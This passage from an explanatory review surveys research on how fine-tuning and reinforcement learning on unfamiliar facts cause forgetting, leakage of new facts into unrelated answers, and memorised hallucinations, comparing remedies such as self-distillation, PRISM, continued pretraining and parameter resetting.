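| Standard SFT with unknown facts deleted | – | 95.8 |

Accuracy on old facts fell from a peak of 93 percent by about 2 points with self-distillation and 15 with standard SFT. Deleting the unknown facts protected old ones best, but the model then learned nothing new. But on weakly known facts, self-distillation reached about 13 percent accuracy, compared with 4 or 5 percent after deletion.

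Restricting the size of parameter changes worked less well. LoRA and three kinds of penalty on the parameters all left accuracy on old facts between 78 and 84 percent. Self-distillation restricts the model's predictions instead, and which predictions it restricts seems to matter. In a test with 10,000 invented places, restricting only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position kept forgetting to about 3 points. Restricting 76 random tokens left forgetting at about 10 points, the same as standard SFT. This fits the interference explanation, in which a new answer does harm by overtaking other plausible answers.

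Training only the attention layers suits a developer who wants the model to learn a format but no new facts. The model learned the task slightly less well this way, answering 94.6 percent of the known training questions correctly, compared with 99.0 percent after standard SFT. It kept 93.1 percent of old facts when all the attention layers were trained, and between 90.1 and 92.7 percent when only one component of those layers was trained. These results contradict an appendix to the paper, which says that developers must train only one component to prevent forgetting.

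Kaplan and colleagues also tried both methods in their Alpaca experiment. They did not have to sort the facts into known and unknown first, which is a practical advantage over filtering. The table shows accuracy on 229 known facts after five epochs. It also shows the share of general requests on which a language model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer after four epochs.

| Training method | Known facts answered correctly (%) | Drop from highest accuracy, in points | Answers preferred (%) |
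|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.0 | – | 38.8 |
| Standard SFT | 79.5 | 7.4 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 85.2 | 1.7 | 52.3 |
| Attention layers only | 86.0 | 0.9 | 47.2 |

Standard SFT had the highest accuracy, after three epochs. The "drops" for the other two methods are measured from that peak, which neither method reached, and both ended with higher accuracy than they started with. A developer who stopped standard SFT after three epochs would have kept slightly more facts than with either alternative. But the researchers chose the fourth epoch because answer quality peaked there in the fully trained models, and by then standard SFT had fallen to 80.3 percent. Self-distillation's lead in answer quality is within the normal variation between runs.

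These tests cover only facts that the base model already knew, and self-distillation doesn't teach a model to decline questions about anything else.

### Penalising confidence in doubtful claims

PRISM, the method that Xu and colleagues introduce, adjusts training at the words that state facts. It extracts atomic claims from each training answer, marks the tokens that express them and gives each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support. If a sentence relies on a riskier earlier one, it takes on that sentence's score. The model then minimises

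*L* = *L*_SFT + *λ* × average of *αₜ* × (−log(1 − *pₜ*))

where *pₜ* is the probability that the model gives to token *t* of the training answer, and the average runs over the marked tokens. The paper calls the marking a mask, but it doesn't hide anything. *L*_SFT still trains the model on every token, and the mask only shows where the penalty on high confidence can apply.

The penalty's weight, *αₜ*, equals the risk score if both of these conditions hold, and is zero otherwise:

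- The training token is already the model's most probable choice.
- It would remain so if its probability were multiplied by (1 − risk) and the other tokens shared the difference in proportion to their probabilities.

Xu and colleagues added the second condition so that the penalty would not push the model towards a different answer. Oddly, the condition also exempts the claims with the least support, so they receive only ordinary training, which does nothing to discourage confidence in them. Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.9 and its closest rival has 0.05. With a risk of 0.5, the adjusted probabilities are 0.45 and 0.275, so the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.8, they are 0.18 and 0.41, so it doesn't. At a risk of 1, the condition can never hold.

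The researchers trained models on real users' prompts with answers written by DeepSeek-V3, and compared PRISM with ordinary SFT and with NOVA filtering. The general tests covered exam knowledge, maths, coding and instruction following.

| Base model | Factual: SFT | Factual: NOVA | Factual: PRISM | General: SFT | General: NOVA | General: PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 74.01 | 74.35 | 74.49 | 75.35 | 74.11 | 77.06 |
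| Qwen 3 8B | 72.98 | 74.89 | 75.73 | 73.86 | 77.78 | 77.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.47 | 67.15 | 72.91 | 47.31 | 49.14 | 47.97 |

PRISM improved both averages for every base model, whereas filtering lowered Llama's factual average by more than 4 points. Keeping the data may therefore be safer, but PRISM's gains are small and may be partly due to chance. After ordinary SFT, Qwen 3 8B scored only 45.7 on instruction following, compared with 60.8 for the smaller Qwen model and about 61 or 62 for the 8B model with every other method. That one low score accounts for all of PRISM's gain on the general tests. PRISM's results also depend on *λ*. Of the four values tried on Qwen 3 4B, only 0.1 beat ordinary SFT on both averages.

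All three factual tests supplied the model with reference text or retrieved passages, so they provide little evidence about its ability to recall facts from memory, which is what training on unknown facts impaired.

### Teaching the missing facts first

Whether a fact is unknown depends on the base model, so a developer can also change the base model. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, looked for training examples that models still got wrong after SFT. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question and asked it several times. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3 percent of the examples remained unlearned.

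Unknown facts may do little harm while they stay unlearned, but someone building a medical assistant may need the model to learn them. Xue and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Extract the facts from the unlearned examples and find those that the base model almost never gets right.
2. Collect about 20 documents on each unfamiliar subject from Wikidata, Google Search and OpenAI's o1 model.
3. Continue pretraining on a mixture of 20 percent these documents and 80 percent general text.
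4. Repeat SFT with the original examples.

Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9.4 to 14.1 percent, including 12.5 percent on the medical test. Running SFT for longer helped only slightly.

These results show that the models gained knowledge, but not that they hallucinated less. Extra medical text would probably improve a medical exam score even if SFT caused as much forgetting as before. Further pretraining could also interfere with old facts by teaching new ones, which is a reason to mix in general text. A short list of documents may not be enough, because a model can need to see a fact worded many different ways before it learns it.

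The same paper offers an alternative to deleting all training examples that contradict each other. Xue and colleagues removed an example if another language model judged it wrong. If both examples seemed correct, they kept both but placed them in different batches so the model didn't train on them at the same time. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 2.9 points, and they report that the method worked better than deleting every conflicting example.

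### When a new fact leaks into other answers

Learning a fact can also make a model use it where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) taught models 1,320 short texts, one at a time. The texts ranged from plain facts to nonsense, and each ended with one of 12 keywords. After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also gave vermilion as a colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

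They measured this leakage, which they call priming, as the average of

*P*_after(keyword) / *P*_before(keyword)

over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colour. Leakage to other themes was much weaker. The best predictor was how surprising the keyword was in its text before training. If the model gave it a probability below about 1 in 1,000, leakage was likely. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce the pattern in PaLM 2.

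A developer can calculate that probability without questioning the model or checking any facts, so it could be an easy way to find the texts that need attention. Sun and colleagues rewrote some of these texts instead of deleting them. For a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion, the rewrite first described them as bright red-orange instead of yellow, which made "vermilion" more probable. On 48 of the texts that leaked most, such rewrites reduced the leakage score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and 50 percent in Gemma 2B and Llama 7B, and the models still learned the original texts.

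A second remedy changes the model's parameters instead of the texts. After 20 training steps, the researchers restored the earlier values of the 8 percent of parameters that had changed most. In PaLM 2, this reduced the leakage score by a median of 96 percent. The model still retained the new text and predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. Gemma 2B and Llama 7B gave similar results.

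The researchers found this by accident and don't know why it works. Resetting only the top 4 percent of changes had little effect. Because the score is a ratio, a 96 percent reduction could still leave a keyword several times more likely than it was before training. Most experiments taught a single text, often a deliberately absurd one, so it isn't clear that resetting parameters would work as well after SFT on thousands of ordinary facts.

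### False statements that arise during training

Every method so far deals with text that exists before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model writes much of its own training text. For a factual question, it usually makes several attempts, each with reasoning followed by an answer. A program rewards the attempts with correct answers, and training makes everything in those attempts more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning.

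Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models remember these statements. They trained six Qwen and OLMo models on TriviaQA and on questions about a set of stories and articles. Between 27 and 55 percent of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim. The researchers took false claims from attempts with correct final answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the model's own claim as one of four options. For a false claim *h*, the memorisation score was

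*m*(*h*) = average recall of *h* after training on it − recall of *h* just before

where recall means choosing the false claim. It rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points. For false claims that the models made about questions outside the training set, which received no reward, it rose by 0.17 points.

The other options in the test also seem to have been false, so the 4.83 percent increase mainly reflects a growing preference for one false claim over others, not how much more often the models stated these falsehoods. However, the models also assigned the rewarded claims a higher probability when the researchers measured it without multiple choice. When "None of the above" replaced one of the options, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training on the claim.

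Retracting a claim made almost no difference to how well models retained it. If a model's reasoning placed Mount Everest in Arizona and then corrected the mistake, the model retained the false location about as well as one it had never corrected. Models also retained the false claims through a second epoch.

A filter can't delete statements that the model has not yet written, so this source of error remains even when every question and answer in the training set is accurate. Teaching the facts first did not prevent it either. The models trained on the stories and articles were further pretrained on those texts before SFT, yet their average memorisation score was 5.66 points, compared with 4.01 on TriviaQA.

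Filtering the questions might still help, because memorisation was strongest on the hardest ones. The usual reward formula compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If a model makes eight attempts at a question and earns 1 point for each correct answer, a lone correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.65. If seven attempts are correct, each has an advantage of about 0.38. Training therefore reinforces a false claim in the lone correct attempt about seven times as strongly as a false claim in one of the seven. Removing questions that the model rarely answers correctly could reduce this effect, but the model would get less practice on difficult facts. Atmakuru and Goyal did not test removing these questions.

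They did test a KL penalty, which, like self-distillation, keeps the model close to its starting point. It reduced the memorisation score by only 0.52 points on average. Its weight was 0.001, so a stronger penalty might reduce the score further, though it could also slow the learning that training is meant to produce.

A more direct remedy is to reward accurate reasoning as well as correct answers. Training with Kang and colleagues' reward model, which scored the accuracy of whole biographies, made a model more truthful. But checking every sentence of a long chain of reasoning would be expensive, and developers would have to decide whether to penalise false claims that the model later corrects. Penalising them might stop the model from memorising them, but it could also make the model less likely to try ideas and reject them, a habit that helps in maths and coding.
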